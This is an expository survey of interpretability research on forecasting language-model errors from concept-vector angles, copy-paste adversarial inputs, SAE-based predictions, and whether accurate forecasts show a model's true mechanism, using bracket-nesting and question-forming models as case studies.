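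## Forecasting which combinations a language model gets wrong

A model's whole response to a combination is hard to predict, but it may be easier to predict whether its answer will be wrong. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the angles between vectors for the separate concepts to rank combinations by how likely a language model is to fail on them. Such a ranking would help testers who can't test every combination. For example, any fact can be paired with any language, but somebody has to translate each question before testing the model on it.

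### Why small angles might cause errors

Features in superposition overlap, but the recovery guarantees described earlier show that an ideal decoder could still read them. Lu and colleagues suspect that the later layers of a language model are not ideal decoders and that activations contain some noise. They call this lossy superposition.

Noise does more harm when two features have similar directions. Suppose, for example, that the directions are (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), about 16 degrees apart. A linear probe that reads the first feature without interference from the second has to be perpendicular to the second direction, which makes it (1, −3.43). Its length is 3.57, so noise of size 0.1 in the activation vector can change its reading by up to 0.36. If the second direction is (0.28, 0.96) instead, about 74 degrees from the first, the probe is (1, −0.29) and the same noise changes the reading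 by at most 0.10.

The theorems behind the hypothesis put an upper limit on the error, and that limit rises as the directions get closer, but they don't imply that a model will make a mistake whenever two directions are close. A model may also correct for interference, so only experiments can show how well angles predict errors. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that any network computing in superposition must correct for interference, and presents evidence that language models do.

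### The compositional interference score

For a set S of concept directions a₁, a₂ and so on, the compositional interference score is

CI = maxᵢ (1/|S|) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Each direction's value is the sum of its absolute cosine similarities with all the others, divided by the number of directions. The score is the largest of these values. For two directions, the score is half their absolute cosine similarity. The 16-degree pair therefore scores 0.96 ÷ 2 = 0.48 and the 74-degree pair scores 0.28 ÷ 2 = 0.14, so the model should fail more often on the 16-degree pair.

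Adding a third direction perpendicular to both members of the 16-degree pair lowers the score to 0.96 ÷ 3 = 0.32. The division keeps long combinations from scoring high merely because they are long, but it also makes a risky pair look safer when a harmless concept is added.

### Estimating the concept vectors

Lu and colleagues use a model's activations directly, because SAEs would bring further assumptions and practical difficulties. They estimate the vectors differently for each of their three tasks:

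- **SCAN** is a benchmark of artificial commands such as "jump twice". The vector for "jump" is the average activation on that word over the training commands that contain it.
- **Multihop questions** have two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The model processes "author of 1984" and "birthyear of George Orwell" separately, and its activation on the last token of each is the vector for that step.
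- **Multilingual factual recall** combines a fact with a language. The English version of the question supplies the vector for the fact. The language has a whole set of perpendicular directions, which capture 99% of the variation in the model's activations on 1,200 passages in that language.

These parts are not always isolated. The vector for "jump" comes from commands that combine "jump" with other words, and the question about George Orwell already contains the answer to the first step.

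In real language models, activations cluster by type of prompt or task, and what a cluster's activations have in common can hide the concepts that distinguish them. Suppose two questions have the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99 because they share the large first component. If the cluster's mean is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular.

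On multihop questions, the method worked only with this subtraction. The correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.21 with it and +0.18 without it. Within each pair of clusters, higher scores went with more errors even without the subtraction. But some pairs had both higher scores and higher accuracy than others, so the trend reversed when Lu and colleagues pooled the pairs.

### The validation set

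Lu and colleagues say that they predict failures without evaluating the model on combined inputs, but this is true only of the combinations in the test. They choose the layer that supplies the activations by running the model on combined inputs in a validation set, which contains 10% of the examples, and checking its answers. For the multilingual task, they also use the validation set to decide how much variation the language directions should capture. Someone with a new task would therefore need some combined inputs with known answers before making any forecasts.

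This weakens the claim about the resources needed more than it weakens the results, because a layer number and a variance threshold can't store the outcomes of individual test questions. The chosen layers were also typically near the middle of the model, at layer 5 of 10 for SCAN, 13 of 27 for multihop questions and 12 of 27 for multilingual recall. A fixed rule such as "use the middle layer" might make the validation set unnecessary, although the choice for multihop questions in the larger Qwen2.5-14B was layer 37 of 48.

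### SCAN

A SCAN model translates each command into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 80% of the distinct commands, always with 100,000 training examples. The activation vectors had between 8 and 64 dimensions, and fewer dimensions should force more superposition. Increasing the share of commands from 4% to 80% raised accuracy on the test commands from 79% to 99.9% with 64 dimensions, and from 17% to 96% with eight.

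The main measure of a ranking is its PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of combinations so far that the model gets wrong, and recall is the share of all its errors found so far. PR-AUC is the average precision over all levels of recall. The baseline is the PR-AUC of a random ranking, which is about the model's overall error rate.

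With 12 dimensions and 4% coverage, the ranking's PR-AUC was 0.459, against a baseline of 0.297, the model's error rate. With 64 dimensions and 8% coverage, the PR-AUC was 0.146 against a baseline of 0.043. The ranking beat the baseline significantly in all 11 models for which Lu and colleagues report this measure, though in one model the PR-AUC was only 0.026 against a baseline of 0.017. The correlation between score and errors sometimes vanished or reversed when models were almost always right, but those models made few errors to predict.

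Lu and colleagues also plot accuracy on the combinations predicted to be hardest. The curves generally start low and rise towards the model's average as easier combinations are added, but the paper includes no numerical values for the low end.

In 11 of 13 models, the score correlated with correctness more strongly than word frequency or co-occurrence did, so it does not simply reflect which words are common in training. But its correlation was never stronger than −0.28. The score was less useful for commands with only two concepts, where many errors came from confusing operators, such as jumping three times for "jump twice".

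A further experiment used 75 models trained on identical data from different random starts. On average, a model's own ranking predicted its errors better than about 55% of the other models' rankings did. This is significantly more than half (p = 0.008), so the angles contain information about the individual model, but in nearly half of the comparisons another model's angles were at least as useful.

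### Multihop questions and facts in other languages

For real language models, Lu and colleagues kept only examples where the model could handle each part separately. Llama-3.2-3B still answered only about 22% of the multihop questions correctly. The table shows the multihop results for all three models, along with selected results for multilingual recall:

| Task | Model | Error rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
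| Multihop questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Multihop questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Multihop questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Japanese | Llama-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.412 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

On Llama-3.2-3B, the gains were significant in all ten languages tested, with the largest in Dutch and the smallest in Korean. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B each had significant gains in nine languages. The exceptions were Japanese for Llama-2-7B, where the gain could be due to chance, and Chinese for Qwen2.5-14B, where the ranking was slightly worse than random.

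The ranking's practical value depends on how common errors are. On multihop questions, Llama-3.2-3B got an average of 87% of the top-ranked questions wrong, while a random selection would contain 78% errors, so the ranking saves a tester little work. For facts in Dutch, the ranking nearly doubled the share of errors, from 22% to 42%.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-14B, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may recall some facts directly in Chinese. It would then have no English fact to combine with a language, so the angle between the two would be irrelevant. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and have not tested it.

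Another irregularity in the multihop results for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B was that accuracy did not rise steadily within roughly the top 10% of the ranking, the part a tester with a small budget would examine. Lu and colleagues suggest that very similar concepts may help each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that networks can arrange correlated features so that their overlap improves reconstruction. The interference score measures only the size of an overlap, so it does not distinguish helpful overlaps from harmful ones.

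Forecasts for whole categories of questions were less reliable. Across multihop datasets, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.61 for Llama-3.2-3B, but weaker and not significant for the other two models. Lu and colleagues describe the correlations for topics within a language as negative in all ten languages, but their table of results on held-out facts has a slightly positive correlation for Vietnamese and significant correlations in only five languages.

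The comparisons on language models are also weaker than those on SCAN, because the only baseline apart from variants of the score is a random ranking. Lu and colleagues point out that statistics about these models' training data are rarely available. But they could have tested a simpler predictor, such as how confident the model is when it answers each single-step question.

### Wrong, but not how

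The score ranks a model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but does not predict which wrong answer the model will give. In the "red boat" example, a high score might have flagged the answer as likely to be wrong, but it could not have predicted that the answer would be −0.5.

The score also runs into the binding problem, because it depends only on which concepts are present. "Jump twice and walk" and "walk twice and jump" use the same words, so they have the same score, even if a model gets only one of them right.

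Lu and colleagues use no SAE latents or labels, so their forecasts would be the same however good an SAE trained on the model was. Their results therefore can't confirm any particular dictionary, but they support a geometric account in which models fail more often on concepts whose vectors are close together.

Other forecasts of correctness require more than the separate concepts. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how well a model's representations preserve compositional structure, but Lu and colleagues note that this requires activations from combined examples. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the variables that normally produce the right answer are present inside the model. This method predicted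 correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than methods that ignore causal roles, but it requires the input itself.

A correct answer does not show that the model composed the parts. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, found a subnetwork that correctly translated 91% of sentences with a combination of syntactic structures withheld from training, compared with 47% for the whole model. However, the subnetwork relied partly on a method that did not use syntactic structure.

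### Copy-paste inputs

Older work predicts the answers themselves. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) labelled neurons with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They built each formula with a search that adds one concept at a time and keeps the versions that best match the inputs that activate the neuron. They studied neurons in the last hidden layer, where the weight between a neuron and an output class shows how strongly the neuron supports that class.

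Mu and Andreas then looked for neurons whose labels included something irrelevant to the class the neuron supported. In a network that classifies scenes, one neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network classified it as a clean room. Another neuron, which responded to water that was not blue, supported "swimming hole". Turning the water blue changed the classification to "grotto". The blue water had the same effect on several other networks, but the igloo did not.

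They did the same for natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". In one example, the first sentence said that three women were preparing a meal, and the second said that the ladies were cooking. Changing the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" switched the model's answer from implication to contradiction, but the correct answer was now neither. In two of the four published examples, the edit changed the correct answer but the model kept its old one, as expected from the neuron's label.

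Mu and Andreas report no overall success rate. They built the examples by hand around labels that looked exploitable, so it is unclear how often such predictions fail. They also varied the size and position of the pasted images. Pasting in the igloo worked quite reliably, but pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" worked less reliably, and very small images generally had no effect.

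*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) reports success rates for similar inputs, found by an automated search that does not use logical labels. In a test on 100 pairs of original and target classes, 54% of the pasted natural images produced the target class in at least one picture, and 87 pairs had at least one image that worked. In a control, images cut from the centre of pictures of the target class succeeded 10.4% of the time. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because an image counted towards the 54% if it worked in just one picture. None of these figures measures how often a neuron's label leads to a correct forecast.

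Mu and Andreas come closer to testing an explanation, because their forecasts follow from labels and specify the new answer. Lu and colleagues make vaguer forecasts, but they score the method on every test combination, including those it got wrong. Measuring how well labels predict behaviour would require both specific forecasts and a count of all failures.

### Forecasts from SAE latents

No such study of SAE latents seems to exist, though several from 2026 cover part of it. In the closest, Ma and colleagues predicted a model's outputs with new subsets of its active latents removed. Their additive forecasts ranked subsets less accurately on prompts with larger interactions between latents in 17 of 18 pairings of model and behaviour. In a separate comparison of six SAEs, forecast errors were almost unrelated to how well an SAE reconstructed the activations. But Ma and colleagues measured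 the interactions by running the model on many subsets of the same latents, so they did not work from the individual latents alone.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the angles between latent directions to predict, before running the model, how strongly one must activate a latent to produce a given change in behaviour. The rank correlations reached 0.55 in absolute value on Gemma 2 and 0.27 on Llama 3.1 8B, but each forecast covers only one latent.

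Latents can also help predict mistakes on multiple-choice questions. However, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) finds that many of these latents track the question's format, topic or answer options. In one existing set, 95.5% of the units with nonzero weight failed the paper's check for such artefacts. A latent that predicts errors because it detects a particular format may well give wrong predictions when a familiar topic appears in a new format.

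*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that knowing how a language model performs each operation is enough to predict how it will combine them. The paper tests soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned input vectors that make a model perform an operation such as swapping neighbouring digits. Prompts that worked individually rarely worked when two were put in the same input. Across seven models, average accuracy was at most 7.6% in that case, but at least 88% when the model applied the two prompts in separate runs.

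Training a soft prompt alongside fixed partners raised the median accuracy of the pairs to 98.0% on a small Qwen model. The researchers then replaced the partners with other soft prompts for the same operations, each at least 90% accurate alone, and the median fell to 12.7%. Both versions of a partner would have the same label, so a forecast based on labels would have predicted no change. The median was 0% with partners for operations left out of that training. Features that a model learned together during its own training may combine more predictably than soft prompts, which are added from outside.

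## Whether a correct forecast shows that the mechanism is right

An explanation can predict what a model does and still be wrong about how the model does it. The XOR lookup table, for example, gave the correct output for all 16 of its inputs but described the wrong mechanism. In a stranger case, found in experiments with withheld inputs, part of a model signals a behaviour but works against it.

### Two rules that agree on familiar strings

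In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The test used 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule, so a model that accepts them all is counting and one that rejects them all is checking the nesting. The table also includes a third rule, which looks only at the first symbol:

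| String | Kind | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | familiar | accept | accept | accept |
|(( | familiar | reject | reject | accept |
| )()) | familiar | reject | reject | reject |
|)( | new | accept | reject | accept |
| )(() | new | accept | reject | reject |

The models had one to three layers and also differed in their number of attention heads, random starting weights, order of training data and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they disagreed widely on the new ones. Sixty-six models accepted every new string, while about a tenth rejected at least 90% of them. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

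Eighteen one-layer models, all trained without weight decay, accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where it would have been right only 75% of the time, because every valid string begins with an opening bracket but so do half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to override it on familiar strings but not on others. In support of this, many other one-layer models seemed to pass through the same phase during training, and none of those trained with weight decay still used the rule at the end. An account of one of these 18 models could be right about every familiar string and still fail on new ones, because the model does something different on them.

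### Heads that signal a rule and suppress it

Li and colleagues forecast each model's rule from its attention heads, which set how much information a token takes from each earlier token. They looked at where each head attended at the end of a familiar string. A violation is a position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, such as the third position in `())(`. They classed a head as hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

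Nearly all models with hierarchical heads had violation-detecting heads, sign-matching heads, or both. Violation-detecting heads attend mostly to violations. Sign-matching heads, which were much more common, do so only if the string's last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other positions. The new strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so their last position is never a violation. If sign-matching heads behave the same way on these strings, they will attend to the positions that are not violations.

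A hierarchical head was a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head.

When the held-out models were chosen at random, a much simpler forecast based only on training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay) had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the forecast based on hierarchical heads. When Li and colleagues instead held out every model with a particular depth and weight decay, the forecast from settings scored 0.54, close to chance, and the forecast from heads scored 0.73. The heads therefore carry information that the settings lack, but it matters mainly when the settings are unfamiliar.

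Li and colleagues then forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier position. Models with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the new strings, as one would expect if those heads help to apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more. These models tended to follow the nesting rule, yet the attention pattern of their sign-matching heads was making them follow it less. The results were similar when the researchers flattened one head's attention at a time, or gave each head its average pattern instead of a flat one.

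Earlier theoretical work proved that a model can check nesting with completely flat attention. One way is to count each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. In the first layer, each position averages the values up to that point, which gives 1, 0, −1/3 and 0 for `())(`. The MLP turns negative averages positive and sets the rest to zero, leaving 0, 0, 1/3 and 0. In the second layer, the end token averages these four numbers and gets 1/12. Any result above zero means that the string breaks the nesting rule. If the second layer attends only to the other positions, as a sign-matching head does on new strings, it leaves out the 1/3, gets 0 and misses the violation. The trained models may work differently, but a head could suppress the nesting rule in this way. Li and colleagues suspect that sign-matching heads are either side effects of learning to nest or parts that malfunction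 on unfamiliar strings.

The suppression appears when heads are classified as sign-matching by their behaviour on the new strings. When Li and colleagues instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a real forecast must, removing the patterns tended to reduce rejections for both types. This is partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones. Of the models with a head that was sign-matching on new strings, 94% followed the nesting rule, so a part can indicate a rule and still suppress it. But the experiment doesn't show that the heads used for the forecasts were mostly suppressors.

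Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who had tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

### Forming questions

The second study used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in the training sentences, but not in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

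Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that attended strongly to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences, and found them in 59 of the 79 models. The published precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.85 imply that about 45 of those 59 models followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The presence of such heads is a useful signal, but much weaker than the one for brackets. This may be partly because the main auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences, so a head labelled as attending to it may be following position instead of grammar.

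Removing these heads' patterns changed the use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, so here the heads signalled the rule without noticeably supporting or suppressing it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the suppression in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

### Causal variables as predictors of errors

Huang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, successfully used causal variables to predict correct answers, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: choosing which of two names completes a sentence, judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction.

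For each task, they started from a hypothesis about the intermediate variables. In the price task, these are whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. They located a variable by searching for a part of the activation space whose contents, when copied from one input to another, change the answer as the hypothesis implies. Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

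1. Run the model on a new input, and record its answer and the contents of that part of the activation space.
2. Copy the contents into the model's runs on several familiar inputs that it answers correctly.
3. Measure how often those runs now give the answer that the copied variable implies.

If the variable produced the model's answer to the new input, it should produce the corresponding answer in other contexts too. If it doesn't, the model probably got its answer in some other way and is more likely to be wrong. Counterfactual simulation therefore checks an answer the model has already given rather than forecasting it.

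Huang and colleagues tested the methods under ten changes that should not affect the logic of the correct answers, such as typos, translation and distracting text. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation did best under eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. When the names task was in a new language, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt. On the price task, changing the currency format lowered that probe's AUC from 0.955 to 0.627, but lowered counterfactual simulation's only from 0.907 to 0.856.

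These comparisons change the method as well as the features. A fairer comparison applies the same kind of probe to the causal variables and to the rest of the activation space. Averaged over the ten changes in the published results, the AUC is 0.78 for the causal variables and 0.68 for the rest. The causal variables scored higher under seven of the ten changes, but clearly lower for reworded prompts in the names task (0.665 against 0.749).

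A strong causal effect did not guarantee a good prediction. Some representations in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly when copied between inputs, but were poor at predicting errors on new inputs. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes the variables that these representations encode, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

The two studies need not conflict, because they predict different things. Li and colleagues compared models with one another. If sign-matching heads develop mainly in models that learn nesting, their presence identifies those models, regardless of what the heads do. Huang and colleagues compared answers from a single model, where a head is present on every input, so its presence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Separating them requires something that varies with the input and affects the answer.

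Sign-matching heads have a causal effect on the model's behaviour, since removing their patterns changes it, but the effect is in an unexpected direction. Li and colleagues did not compare causal with non-causal heads as predictors, so their results don't show that ignoring causal roles gives better forecasts.

### Simplified models on new inputs

An explanation is often a simplified copy of the model or of one of its parts. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about such copies in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer Transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models do this with a head in the second layer that compares vectors to find the last unmatched opening bracket.

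Friedman and colleagues reduced these vectors to the few dimensions that captured most of their variance. With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises. Grouping the vectors into clusters had a similar effect.

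This is probably because the largest dimensions capture coarse distinctions, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. Finer distinctions contribute little variance and seldom matter on familiar strings, but the model relies on them for harder strings. A simplification that keeps only the dimensions that account for most of the variance tends to discard these finer distinctions.

Another simplification gave all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original on every test except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model was slightly more accurate, so this time the simplification overestimated the original's accuracy. This simplification doesn't depend on any data, so a simplified model can differ from the original on unfamiliar inputs even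 when it wasn't fitted to familiar ones.

Friedman and colleagues also trained slightly larger models to complete Java code. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The mismatch was worst for names that had already occurred in the code, which a model can copy. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these names to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting caused no such mismatch. All of these models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

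Later work on SAEs and transcoders, which are learned simplifications, also found that close reconstruction is a poor guide to behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and corrected their output with one trained linear map. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, although the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Adding more terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems not to affect what the model writes.

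Errors can also cancel between layers, so a test that replaces all the layers at once could miss them. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to reproduce a reasoning model's predictions, and tests them by replacing only some of the model's layers. When the researchers left out one term of the training loss, the internal vectors still matched the reasoning model's closely, but mixtures of replaced and original layers predicted much worse. Despite the close match, some replacement layers did not work properly separately from the others.

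Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. In the worst layer for GPT-2's SAE, the overlap was 0.27, or eight or nine shared latents. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, whose predicted next token changed for 21% of such sentences. Ladner and Althoff then retrained one of the SAEs to stay accurate on altered inputs, which lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 latents were guaranteed to remain. An explanation based on latents may therefore give different causes for sentences that mean nearly the same thing.

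### Prediction or mechanism

Li and colleagues defend the view that an explanation's value lies in predicting behaviour. They compare it to instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, which holds that theories are tools for predicting observations. Realists hold that good theories also describe things that exist. A geneticist can use red hair to predict how someone responds to painkillers, even if the hair itself doesn't affect the response. Similarly, a hierarchical head can indicate that a model has learned nesting without being the part that applies it.

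Their best argument is that descriptions of mechanisms can also fail on new inputs. A quarter of the sign-matching heads changed their pattern on new strings, so a description of those heads would have been wrong there, even though the forecast that the model follows the nesting rule could still be correct. Interventions are also hard to interpret. If removing a part has no effect, a backup may have taken over, and that backup may fail on other inputs.

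The opposing view is that an explanation must also identify the real mechanism. The best argument for this comes from the same bracket models. Suppose an engineer wants a model to follow the nesting rule less strictly, and removes the sign-matching pattern because it predicts rule-following so well. The model will instead follow the rule more strictly, so a correct forecast about new strings can still mislead someone who uses it as a guide to changing the model.

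A forecast also depends on what links the sign to the behaviour. The training settings predicted the bracket models' rules better than the heads did, but only when the settings were familiar. The correlation between settings and rules didn't help at new settings, though someone who knew why depth and weight decay favour a particular rule might have been able to predict what would happen there.

Lee and colleagues combine the two standards. They argue that only predictions on new inputs can show which of two readings, such as "doctor" and "male" in their translation example, justifies an intervention. This argument is persuasive, but predictions can't distinguish readings that agree on every input, as with the two multiplication programs mentioned earlier. Only an intervention can distinguish those, and the difference matters only to someone who wants to change the program or know how it works.

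Recent frameworks measure whether a forecast is correct separately from whether the mechanism is right. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose five kinds of evaluation and hold that none is enough alone. One is causal validity, which covers whether the identified parts are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Another includes how much an explanation improves people's predictions on held-out inputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when one language model can stand in for another, separates agreement in outputs from agreement in internal responses to altered inputs.

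Much of the dispute is therefore about which claim a forecast supports. Correct predictions on new strings are direct evidence that a model follows the nesting rule. They are only weak evidence that a particular head makes it follow the rule, because the head's activity would predict the behaviour equally well if it were a side effect. To show that the head is responsible, a researcher has to intervene on it, preferably with the new inputs as well as the familiar ones.

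### One model or many

If a sign correctly predicts behaviour across a population of models, it is reliable for models trained in similar ways. For the bracket models, finding a hierarchical head in another two- or three-layer model from the same set of experiments would justify considerable confidence that the model follows the nesting rule. Finding no such head would justify much less confidence that the model doesn't follow the rule, since about a third of the models that followed it had none. Even a correct forecast based on finding a head would not show what the head does in that particular model. If the sign fails across a new population, it is not useful there, but some of the original models may still work as described.

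Correctly forecasting which of two rules a model follows proves little, because a guess would be right half the time. The evidence has to come from the model's responses to many withheld inputs. If an account predicts most of these responses and simpler predictors don't, then the accounts that made different predictions are wrong. This doesn't rule out accounts that made the same predictions, even those that wrongly describe the model's internal steps. Successful interventions can rule out more of them.

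Forecasts for individual models are also hard to make. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition to predict, from a model's internals, whether a model that correctly answers an olympiad mathematics problem will still do so when the problem is changed, for example by using different numbers. Two baselines were tested on trial data for an 8-billion-parameter model. A simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier using the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty was large (7.5 and 10 points, respectively), and neither baseline identifies the steps the model uses to solve a problem.

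An account that fails on a model's withheld inputs is wrong as a general account of that model, but it may still be right about the inputs it was based on. The model may have switched to another method on the new inputs, as the 18 first-symbol models did, or the account may have been wrong from the start and matched the familiar data by luck. To tell which, a researcher can check whether the account's intermediate steps occur and control the answer, both on the familiar inputs and on those where the account failed. If the steps control the answer only on the familiar inputs, the account should be limited to those inputs and should describe what determines the answer on the others. If they never controlled the answer, the account was wrong about the familiar inputs too.
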